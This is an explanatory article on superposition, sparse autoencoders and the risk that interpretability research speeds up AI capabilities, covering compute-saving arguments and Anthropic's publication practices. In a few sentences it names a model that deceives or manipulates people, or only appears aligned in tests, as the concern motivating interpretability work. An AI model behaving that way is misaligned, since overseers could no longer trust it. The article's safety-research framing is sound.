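# Publishing superposition research: how interpretability researchers have judged the risk of speeding up AI capabilities

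## What are superposition and sparse dictionary learning, and why might publishing on them carry a risk?

Neural networks appear to store more features of their input than they have dimensions, which causes some mixing between features. Researchers call this superposition, and the main method they use to separate the features is sparse dictionary learning. Both are part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which people try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Many people in the field do this work for the sake of AI safety, but some of them have worried that a good account of how networks store information would also help developers build stronger or cheaper models. Researchers have therefore had to consider whether to publish such work.

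### Features and polysemantic neurons

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list, called the layer's activation. An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. In many layers, each number is the output of one unit, or neuron, and the simplest way to explain such a layer would be to say what each neuron responds to.

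This works for some neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that supplied much of the vocabulary used here, gives the example of curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns very little from knowing that one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in the same classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

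So researchers look for a better unit than the neuron, which they call a feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", but the term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but this seemed too broad because it would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, because a protein-folding model might represent a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. They loosely defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. More than two years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed the nature of features among the field's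 most significant open questions.

Researchers model a feature as a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. When several features are present, their contributions add up, so with feature values $f_i$ and directions $w_i$, the activation is $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$.

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles, and their number can grow exponentially with $m$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions if the feature directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading off one feature also picks up a trace of another. Sparsity limits this interference. Most features are absent from most inputs (few passages of text mention Martin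 Luther King), so two overlapping features seldom appear together.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, are a symptom of superposition but don't prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates this with two features, each aligned with its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. The survey therefore adopts a definition that doesn't refer to neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error.

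Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then restore them. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks.

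### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example of interference has three features in a plane. Shi and colleagues place three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, so the dot product of any two, which measures their overlap, is −½. Feature values are zero or positive. Reading off a feature means taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow, then replacing a negative result with zero, a standard neural network operation called ReLU.

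| Features active (each at strength 1) | Dot products with arrows 1, 2, 3 | Reading after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the false signals on the other two arrows and the reading is exact. When two equally strong features are active, each reduces the other's reading, so both come out at half strength. If their strengths are unequal, the weaker feature can disappear entirely. For example, strengths of 1 and 0.4 give readings of 0.8 and zero.

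Some of this loss comes from the simple reading rule. Given the three arrows and a guarantee that at most two features are active, a decoder could recover both values exactly, because every point in the plane lies in the wedge between two of the arrows. But no decoder can recover the values when all three features are equally active, because the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with no active features.

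How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then about 99 in every 100 inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, and on those the reading is perfect. Shi and colleagues also work out a break-even point for a smaller case, where two on-or-off features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is on with probability $p$, sharing gives a total expected squared error of $2p^2$, while keeping one feature and treating the other as always off gives $p$. Sharing therefore gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. This result depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

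### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance. Sparse dictionary learning tries to infer them from a large collection of activations. It looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation is close to a sum of only a few of them. The dictionary has to contain more directions than the space has dimensions, so older techniques such as principal component analysis don't work, because they return at most one direction per dimension.

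The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use a simple form of it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

1. Run text through the model and record the activation $x$ at one layer. In Pythia-70M, the smaller of their two main models, $x$ has 512 numbers.
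2. Multiply $x$ by a matrix $M$, add a bias $b$, and set negative results to zero. This gives the code $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$. The code is typically longer than $x$ (twice as long in some of their runs), and training pushes most of its entries to zero.
3. Rebuild the activation from the code: $\hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$. The directions $f_i$ are the rows of $M$, and together they form the dictionary.
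4. Compare $\hat{x}$ with $x$, and adjust $M$ and $b$ to lower the loss.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the entries of the code, so every nonzero entry increases the loss. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger value makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Cunningham and colleagues also hold every $f_i$ at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lengthen the directions and shrink the code to match, which would reduce the penalty without making the code any sparser.

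The three arrows show what each term measures. Suppose the dictionary consists of the true arrows and the bias is zero. An activation from feature 1 alone gives the code (1, 0, 0), a perfect reconstruction, and a loss of $\alpha$. An activation from features 1 and 2 together gives the code (½, ½, 0), a reconstruction half as long as the activation, and a loss of ¼ + $\alpha$.

After training, someone still has to work out what each entry of the code stands for, usually by looking at the text on which it is active. Cunningham and colleagues found one direction that was active mostly on apostrophes. When they removed it from the model's activation, the prediction for "s" as the next token fell the most.

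Bricken and colleagues worked on a larger scale, though with a tiny model. They collected 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail. They chose the autoencoder over stronger dictionary learning algorithms partly because it can handle that much data, and partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself can't access. Later designs mostly change how the autoencoder produces sparsity. For example, some replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest few entries, and others learn a separate threshold for each entry.

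Many researchers now call the entries of the code "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents, because latents don't always match the model's features. Shi and colleagues give one reason for the mismatch. The penalty is smaller when a single latent represents a conjunction of two properties than when each property has its own latent, so training may merge what the model keeps separate. They also report a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

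### Why safety researchers want a list of features

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought a complete list of its features would be a large step towards this, because researchers could then make claims about every feature, including ones nobody had thought to test for. In their view, a model that represents the world will represent deception too, so the claim that a capable model has no deception feature is unlikely to be true. A more realistic claim would be that none of the features for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, the connected groups of features that carry out particular computations.

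In a model with superposition, neurons don't correspond one-to-one with features, so listing the neurons doesn't list the features. Finding one direction, subtracting it, and looking for the next doesn't work either, because subtracting a direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues therefore used "solution to superposition" to mean any method that lets one list all of a model's features. They saw two basic approaches, which might be combined. One is to train a model that has no superposition, and the other is to take an ordinary model and find its feature directions afterwards by dictionary learning.

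Anthropic's team gave up on the first route within about a year. Bricken and colleagues report that forcing models into extremely sparse activity eliminated superposition but still left polysemantic neurons, because a language model can often achieve a lower loss with a neuron that represents two features vaguely than with one that represents a single feature precisely. That left dictionary learning, which has so far fallen well short of a full list of a model's features. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million latents. The model's performance dropped to that of one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. With so much missing from the reconstruction, researchers can't support claims about everything in the model. Partial lists are still useful for narrower tasks, such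 as watching for a particular feature while the model runs, or turning it up or down to change the model's behavior.

The first of the main works, *Toy Models of Superposition*, appeared in September 2022. Autoencoder papers followed from Cunningham and colleagues in September 2023 and Bricken and colleagues in October 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, appeared in May 2024. They released the paper again as a preprint in May 2026. The review by Sharkey and colleagues dates from January 2025 and the survey by Shi and colleagues from September 2026.

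### Capability externalities

Economists use "externality" for a side effect that falls on people outside a transaction. A capability externality is an unintended gain in what AI systems can do, or in how cheaply they can do it, from research done for another purpose. In the forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) name three ways interpretability could have this effect.

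The shortest route from interpretability research to better capabilities is a direct insight, where a change meant to make a network easier to interpret also makes it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case. Their closest example was Anthropic's work on SoLU, an alternative activation function that made models somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss in performance. Research on superposition could plausibly produce the first case, since a model without superposition would need a different design, which might take less compute to run.

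A finding can also motivate someone else's design, as when interpretability researchers describe a mechanism and an engineer elsewhere builds something around it. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed to two capability papers that cited Anthropic's research on induction heads (parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text) as a core motivation, and noted that the papers' authors had confirmed this.

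The remaining way publishing could speed up capability work is by giving developers better tools. A developer who can check whether a network has learned a given concept, or see which circuit produces a given behaviour, needs less trial and error when adjusting the model. Sparse autoencoders are roughly this kind of tool, even if their makers didn't intend them to be.

Publication matters more on some of these paths than on others. A company can act on its own direct insight without publishing it, but an outside engineer can only build on findings that have reached them, and a tool speeds up other people's work only once they have it. Hobbhahn and Chan granted that most past advances in capability had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, and very little from detailed knowledge of what goes on inside networks. This did not reassure them, because interpretability might have contributed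 so little only because it was not yet good enough to be useful, and they thought it likely that tools which served safety better would also do more for capabilities.

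## How could understanding superposition make models cheaper?

Most neurons in a language model contribute nothing to most words, yet an ordinary network computes every neuron every time. If researchers understood how a network shares its neurons among features, they might find a way to skip the idle ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* contains an early version of this argument. In it, Elhage and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a model without superposition that performs as well as an ordinary one. They asked for safety reasons, but the answer depends on how much a model costs to run.

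### Neurons are not the real constraint

Their first answer was discouraging. Superposition is easy to remove from a toy model by adding a penalty on the size of its activations to the training loss, but the penalty also removes the model's less important features, so the loss rises. They expected this to hurt a language model badly, because many of its features are so rare that each neuron can hold a great many of them. Language models contain information about several of the paper's authors, for example, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with $n$ neurons in superposition may perform as well as a much larger one with $kn$ neurons that each represent a single feature.

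For that to be true, neurons in superposition must be able to compute with features as well as store them. A simple network needs two neurons to compute the absolute value of one feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features and found that, once the features were rare enough, every neuron represented a mixture of them. They couldn't derive a value of $k$ from the experiment because they had increased superposition by making the features rarer, which changed the task, so the losses weren't comparable.

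The comparison between $n$ and $kn$ treats neurons as the scarce resource, but developers pay for computation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). In a standard "dense" network, more neurons mean more computation, because the network computes every neuron for every token even when the result is zero. A network that could skip neurons might have $kn$ of them and use no more computation than a dense network with $n$.

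### Why mixture-of-experts models exploit the same gap

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models already skip neurons. They divide a layer's neurons into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Neurons for German needn't run on French text, as Elhage and colleagues put it, and neurons for Harry Potter needn't run on scientific papers. If one expert in $k$ runs at a time, the model can hold $k$ times as many neurons for roughly the same computation. But it can only skip whole experts, not individual neurons.

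Superposition and MoE both take advantage of the tokens on which a feature is absent. Suppose a feature is present on one token in a thousand. If a dense network gives that feature its own neuron, the neuron's computation is wasted on the other 999 tokens. With superposition, the neuron represents other features as well, while an MoE model avoids much of the computation by leaving the neuron off. A network that does one of these has less to gain from the other, so Elhage and colleagues predicted that MoE models would have less superposition. Later experiments support this. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found less superposition in toy MoE models, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that in real language models a single neuron inside an expert is often enough to identify a concept.

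Elhage and colleagues also considered an extreme case, which they thought was probably too optimistic, where a model spends computation only on active neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, each present on one token in a thousand. That neuron is active on about two tokens in a thousand. Two separate neurons would each be active on one token in a thousand, so the total computation would be the same. The exception is a token with both features, which would require two activations instead of one, but the shared neuron would have confused the features on that token anyway. Sharing therefore saves almost no computation and causes interference, which is why they doubted that superposition would be optimal in such a model. When they compared types of superposition by how much each reduced the loss per activation, their preliminary results also favored dedicated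 neurons, although superposition became as good in the limit.

### A worked example

A layer of 1,000 neurons might represent 8,000 features, each present on 0.1 per cent of tokens. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how many features a real layer has. On average, 8,000 × 0.001 = 8 features would be present on each token.

A layer of 1,000 neurons could plausibly hold 8,000 such features. Elhage and colleagues cite a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For $N$ features of which $a$ are present, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $a \log(N/a)$. With $N$ = 8,000 and $a$ = 8, that is 8 × ln 1,000, or about 55, multiplied by a constant that the bound doesn't specify. A trained layer is a weaker decoder than the algorithms behind the bound, so it would need more dimensions.

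The dense layer computes 1,000 neurons for every token. If a layer of 8,000 single-feature neurons computed only the active ones, it would compute eight on average, an idealised 125-fold reduction from the dense layer's 1,000.

Developers may be able to get much of this saving without removing superposition. Suppose each feature in the dense layer uses five neurons, so each neuron serves 40 features. Each neuron is then active on about 3.9 per cent of tokens ($1 - 0.999^{40}$), and about 39 of the 1,000 are active at once. A developer who could skip the inactive neurons would cut the computation about 25-fold without knowing what any neuron represents. Giving each feature its own neuron would then cut it by another factor of about five. If each feature were spread over more neurons, skipping inactive neurons would save less and separating the features would save more.

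### What the 125-fold figure leaves out

The figure is an idealised limit, not a forecast, partly because eight is only the average number of active neurons per token. If the features occur independently, a model would need room for 15 active neurons to cover more than 99 per cent of tokens, and reserving that much for every token would cut the saving to about 67-fold.

A larger omission is the computation needed to find out which neurons are active. In most recent language models, each neuron has three sets of weights, and one of them, the gate, determines whether the neuron is active. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, a paper from Meta, point out that the model has to compute every gate before it can skip anything else. If a fraction $s$ of the neurons is inactive, computation falls by a factor of $3/(3-2s)$, which can't exceed three. In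 the example, the layer of 8,000 neurons would compute 8,000 gates to find its eight active neurons, then use their 16 remaining sets of weights, for a total of 8,016. The dense layer of 1,000 neurons uses 3,000, so the larger layer would need 2.7 times as much computation.

Choosing neurons with less computation would help. Lomeli and colleagues replaced the gate with a compressed version, which raised the theoretical limit from three to 13.5. On a model with 5.8 billion parameters and 90 per cent of its neurons inactive, they measured a 3.3-fold speedup in the layers that contain the neurons, compared with 2.1-fold for the standard gate.

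An MoE router uses less compute to choose which neurons to run because it selects them in blocks, called experts, but inactive neurons then run whenever they share an expert with an active one. The table shows how much this matters in the example if the 8,000 single-feature neurons are assigned to experts at random, features occur independently, and the model runs every expert with at least one active neuron. It excludes the router's own compute.

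| Neurons per expert | Average number of experts run | Neurons computed | Cost compared with the dense layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.1 of 8 | 5,058 | 5 times higher |
| 100 | 7.6 of 80 | 762 | 1.3 times lower |
| 10 | 8.0 of 800 | 80 | 12.6 times lower |
| 1 | 8 of 8,000 | 8 | 125 times lower |

Real features don't occur independently, and MoE models depend on this. If the eight features on a typical token all belonged to two experts of 100 neurons each, the model would compute only 200 neurons and reduce its computation by a factor of five. Making the experts smaller could reduce it further. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) used one neuron per expert and got better predictions from the same number of FLOPs, but cautioned that this efficiency in FLOPs doesn't translate directly into time savings on current hardware.

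One reason is memory traffic. Chips usually process many tokens together so that they can load each weight once and use it repeatedly. For a batch of 1,000 tokens, the ideal sparse layer has 8,000 neuron activations to compute, compared with a million for the dense layer. But different tokens need different neurons, and if features occur independently, about 5,060 of the sparse layer's 8,000 neurons are active somewhere in the batch. The chip would load the weights of five times as many neurons as the dense layer has, to do 1/125 of the arithmetic. With real text it would load fewer, because tokens in the same passage tend to activate the same neurons.

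Hardware design is another obstacle. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, explain that standard routines for sparse arithmetic are often slower than dense ones on modern graphics processors, because manufacturers have optimised both chips and software for dense arithmetic. The researchers wrote their own routines and trained models in which more than 99 per cent of these neurons were inactive. Whole models ran at most 20.5 per cent faster and trained at most 21.9 per cent faster.

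### Does the argument change the case for mixture-of-experts models?

Elhage and colleagues addressed the capability question in two sentences. They wrote that researchers had already studied MoE models well, and that they didn't "think this changes the capabilities case for them". If anything, they said, superposition might explain why these models hadn't proved more effective, given how compelling the idea had initially seemed.

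Superposition can make the advantage of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer smaller than its neuron count suggests. An MoE layer with 8,000 neurons has eight times as many as a dense layer with 1,000, but if the dense layer already represents 8,000 features in superposition, the extra neurons mainly reduce interference. A developer who learned about superposition would therefore have less reason to expect a large gain from MoE. Chaudhari and colleagues found something similar in toy models with the same total number of parameters. The dense model consistently had a somewhat lower loss than the MoE models, though the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

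That comparison measures how much better the model gets when the number of neurons or the amount of computation is fixed. A developer can also hold performance fixed and ask how far the cost could fall, and here the same argument is more encouraging. It implies that features are active much less often than the neurons they share, so a design could skip far more computation than it does with large experts. As the table shows, most of the possible saving in the example appears only when experts become very small. Elhage and colleagues didn't recommend small experts, and they mentioned "difficult engineering constraints" as a reason for doubt. Still, their reasoning is more useful to developers than the remark suggests, because it gives them a direction to try. The remark is more convincing about whether to use MoE at all than about how to design it.

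Their suggestion about why MoE had disappointed is also dated. By 2025, Chaudhari and colleagues were describing MoE as prevalent in leading language models, such as Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini, mainly because of its efficiency and performance. Superposition may still limit the gain from MoE, but MoE is no longer a general disappointment.

### What each route could give a developer

Superposition could be solved by building a model without it, by finding a dictionary of features afterwards, or by a hybrid of the two. These approaches differ a good deal in how much they would help someone who only wants a cheaper or stronger model.

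**Building models without superposition** is the only route that could reduce running costs by itself, and only if the models also perform well. Elhage and colleagues thought most of the research risk lay in achieving that performance, since a superposition-free model that performed badly would be easier to make and still useful for research. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) started training toy networks with negative biases and obtained neurons that mostly represented single features, with no loss of performance. Adding more neurons had a similar effect but required more computation, which skipping inactive neurons would reduce.

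Anthropic's team later gave up on this route, for a reason that matters less to developers than to interpretability researchers. Bricken and colleagues illustrate it with a neuron that is either on or off and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features.

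This result defeats the purpose if the aim is to read a feature from each neuron. A developer who wants a model that is cheaper to run doesn't need to read the neurons, so the result is no objection to using sparse activity for efficiency. The example also depends on having fewer neurons than features, because with one neuron for each of the four features the loss would be zero. A design that could add neurons with little extra compute would weaken the incentive to mix features, though a language model may always have more rare features than neurons.

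Finding a dictionary of features after training leaves the original model unchanged, so it can't harm performance, but it can't reduce computation either. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from activations the model has already computed, so running it adds computation. In the example, computing 8,000 latents from 1,000 neurons adds 8 million multiplications per token.

A developer could use a good dictionary to see how rare the features are and which occur together. That might help them decide how to divide neurons into experts. A complete list of feature directions could in principle be more useful because, as Elhage and colleagues noted, it would allow someone to "unfold" a model's activations into those of a larger model without superposition. But to save computation, the developer would also need weights that calculate one layer's features directly from the previous layer's, without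 running the dense layer in between, and a list of directions doesn't include those weights.

Even listing a model's features is hard. Nobody knows in advance how many to look for, and the features a dictionary finds are "virtual neurons", which don't correspond to parts of the model's visible structure. For a large model, Elhage and colleagues expected to start from a table with millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and perhaps to look for a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. They also pointed out that interference raises the loss, which helps when training a model without superposition. A researcher who looks for features after training has to deal with however much superposition is left.

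Hybrid approaches change the model enough to make its dictionary easier to find, without trying to remove superposition completely. Elhage and colleagues argued in a footnote that reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss. If training has reached the amount of superposition $u^*$ that gives the lowest loss, the slope of the loss there is zero. Changing the amount by a small $\delta$ then raises the loss by only about $\tfrac{1}{2}L''(u^*)\,\delta^2$, so halving the change cuts the increase to about a quarter. They suggested a penalty on activations as a simple way to do this.

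This is the easiest of the three for a developer to try, because it needs no new architecture and the same penalty leaves more neurons inactive. Cetin and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to get their inactive neurons, and reported a negligible effect on the models' performance on downstream tasks. They measured neuron activity and speed, not superposition, so their result doesn't confirm the footnote, but it does show that a developer can pursue this kind of saving without first finding the model's features.

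### Could a breakthrough cut the cost of transformers tenfold?

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan made the much stronger suggestion that a major breakthrough in understanding superposition could lead to architectures that reduce the compute needed for transformers (the standard design for language models) about tenfold. They gave this as an example of how a few findings might have most of the impact, and didn't support it with a calculation.

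Most of a transformer's neurons are in its feedforward layers, which Cetin and colleagues say account for over 80 per cent of the FLOPs in larger models. Most of the rest is attention, the part that moves information between tokens. If the feedforward share is exactly 80 per cent, the worked example's 125-fold saving there reduces the whole model's computation by a factor of 4.8, because the other 20 per cent stays the same. A tenfold reduction would require a share of about 91 per cent, even with the idealised saving and no computation used to choose neurons, so skipping feedforward neurons is unlikely to achieve it alone. That doesn't rule out the conjecture, since a breakthrough might also reduce the computation needed for attention or allow a smaller model to learn as much.

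Hobbhahn and Chan qualified the conjecture in a footnote, saying that a lot depends on what the solution to superposition looks like. They thought a sparse coding scheme (another name for sparse dictionary learning) was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that would let researchers decode superposed features everywhere in the network. The comparison of the three routes supports this distinction. A sparse autoencoder describes what a dense layer has already computed, whereas an account of the whole network might also explain how features in one layer produce features in the next. With that knowledge, and not just the decoded features, a developer could try to carry out the same computation without the dense layers.

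## How does Anthropic decide what to publish?

Three of the four main papers on superposition and dictionary learning came from Anthropic, so its publishing decisions have strongly influenced what outsiders know about the subject. The company has explained those decisions only in outline. The fullest account is in its 2023 strategy essay, *Core views on AI safety*, and its researchers have added a little in forum comments and in the papers.

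### Three areas of research

In the essay, Anthropic divides its research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task and includes work on making large language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research produces training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In alignment science, researchers test whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. Anthropic puts mechanistic interpretability in alignment science.

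Anthropic attached a publication rule only to capabilities research, which it generally doesn't publish because it doesn't want to speed up progress in what AI can do. It also tries to be careful about demonstrating its best models. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research first, and began deploying it publicly once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic did not promise to publish everything in its other two research areas, although it described itself as releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research".

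These areas are defined by a project's purpose, but the risk of publishing depends on what other people can do with the result. Elhage and colleagues wanted a model without superposition for safety reasons, but work on such a model would fall under Anthropic's definition of capabilities research if the model also ran more efficiently. Anthropic discussed a similar overlap for RLHF, which has commercial value and which some people in AI safety doubt was safety research. Anthropic argued that it was, partly because later safety work, such as using AI to write evaluations, depended on it. This is a good reason to have done the research, but it doesn't settle whether to publish it, because a method can be useful for safety and still speed up other developers.

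One intended use of interpretability also seems to require some openness. Anthropic hopes it will reveal whether a model is aligned or only appears aligned in tests. If alignment turned out to be close to impossible, the company would see its role as collecting evidence of this and warning the world's institutions. Governments and rival developers would probably not be persuaded by evidence from inside a model if nobody outside Anthropic understood the method that produced it.

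### Case-by-case review

Within weeks of the essay's publication, a commenter on a discussion forum asked whether Anthropic had drawn the line between publishing and withholding research in the right place. The commenter argued that if much of Claude's usefulness came from RLHF and related methods, then by holding Claude back in 2022 Anthropic had in effect withheld alignment capabilities research for fear of side effects, so perhaps it should withhold more of that research. The commenter also thought that more interpretability research should perhaps stay private, and cited Hyena, a new architecture whose developers had credited such research as an inspiration.

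Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, replied, "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish." Anthropic considers each release separately and weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal infohazard review, a procedure for deciding whether a finding is too dangerous to share.

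His reply means that the essay's three areas are at most a starting assumption about what Anthropic will release. Interpretability is not exempt from scrutiny just because it belongs to alignment science. The reader said they were satisfied with this answer.

Olah didn't give the criteria, because he thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish. He didn't say why, but one possible reason is that if the company explained that it withheld a certain kind of result because it made training much cheaper, other developers would know where to look.

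Anthropic says so little about this procedure that outsiders can check very little of it. They can see which papers appear, but they don't know how many the reviewers have stopped, delayed or shortened. They also don't know what makes a case difficult enough for formal review, who does that review, or whether any reviewer is independent of the company's commercial side. Olah's most important claim for this subject, that interpretability gets no automatic clearance, is hard to test because the best evidence would be an interpretability result that Anthropic had decided to withhold, and outsiders wouldn't normally hear about one.

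Knowing the procedure isn't enough to predict its result. Two reviewers could both weigh benefit against risk, as Olah described, and still disagree. One who gives a paper one chance in a thousand of leading to the tenfold cut in compute that Hobbhahn and Chan conjectured would probably publish it, while one who thinks the chance is one in ten might not. They would also have to decide how much safety progress is worth a given amount of acceleration, which Olah's answer doesn't specify.

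### What the papers give and leave out

The papers are better evidence of Anthropic's practice. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition interested them because it matters for safety, and they addressed the capability question in a short remark on mixture-of-experts models. They studied toy networks and reported the settings in detail, including how steeply importance declined across the artificial features.

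Bricken and colleagues were at least as open in October 2023. Their one-layer language model again had no commercial value, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They gave the loss function and training algorithm for their autoencoders, and explained how they periodically reset latents that had stopped being active to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The paper has an appendix of advice for readers who want to train their own autoencoders, and comes with visualisations of every feature in 90 dictionaries.

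Anthropic's researchers also published their failures. They reported that they had given up on creating models without superposition, and that standard dictionary learning methods had significant problems with overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the data instead of more general patterns. These reports can save other safety researchers months of work, and can also save time for a developer who wants a cheaper architecture.

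The history of sparse autoencoders gives some support to the case for publishing. According to Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic's 2022 paper prompted other researchers to investigate the method independently, which led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Publishing the problem had therefore brought outside researchers into the search for a solution. By October 2023, Anthropic could also do little to keep the basic method private. Cunningham and colleagues had described it publicly the month before, and Bricken and colleagues describe their own autoencoder as similar to one that another group had used. Withholding the October paper would mainly have kept back its detailed analysis and practical advice.

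In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and still published many details of the autoencoders. They trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The paper also reports less flattering results, such as that about 65 per cent of the latents in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

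Templeton and colleagues also shared what they had learned about using compute well. The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so for a fixed amount of compute, more latents means fewer steps. They found that the loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased, provided that they chose the best split each time. The best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. These findings are useful to anyone who wants to train a large autoencoder, including a competitor studying its own model.

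Most of the details the researchers left out were about Claude. They didn't report the model's size, they removed the units from some plots, and they used a simplified tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Readers can see how the method works and roughly how it scales, but they can't compare the cost of the autoencoders with the cost of the model they describe. That comparison would also have helped safety researchers judge whether anyone could afford a much fuller dictionary.

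### Separating safety from competition

Templeton and colleagues wrote that Claude 3 Sonnet was proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and that this affected some of their decisions about the paper. They referred readers to the 2023 essay for the safety reasons. They didn't say which reason applied to which omission, and the essay doesn't help much, because Anthropic's account of what it publishes doesn't cover model sizes or tokenizers.

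Anthropic's commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate because they often lead to the same decision. Knowing the size of a successful model would help a rival estimate how much computation it needs to match that model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in withholding the number, and also a safety reason if it believes that faster rivals make AI development more dangerous. An outsider who sees only that the number is missing can't tell which reason led Anthropic to withhold it, or whether either would have been enough alone.

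Safety and commercial interests can conflict in other cases. Suppose Anthropic found a cheap way to stop users from misusing a model, and the method did nothing to make models more capable. Other companies could use it to make their models safer, so on safety grounds Anthropic should share it, unless publication would also help attackers get around it. Commercially, Anthropic might prefer to keep the method and advertise a safer product. Commercial interests can also favor publishing a result that carries some capability risk, because impressive interpretability results can bring a company attention and job applicants. Olah mentioned neither lost sales nor good publicity when he described how publication decisions are weighed. A year later he co-authored the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which openly cited competitive reasons, so his description probably left out some of what affects Anthropic's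 releases.

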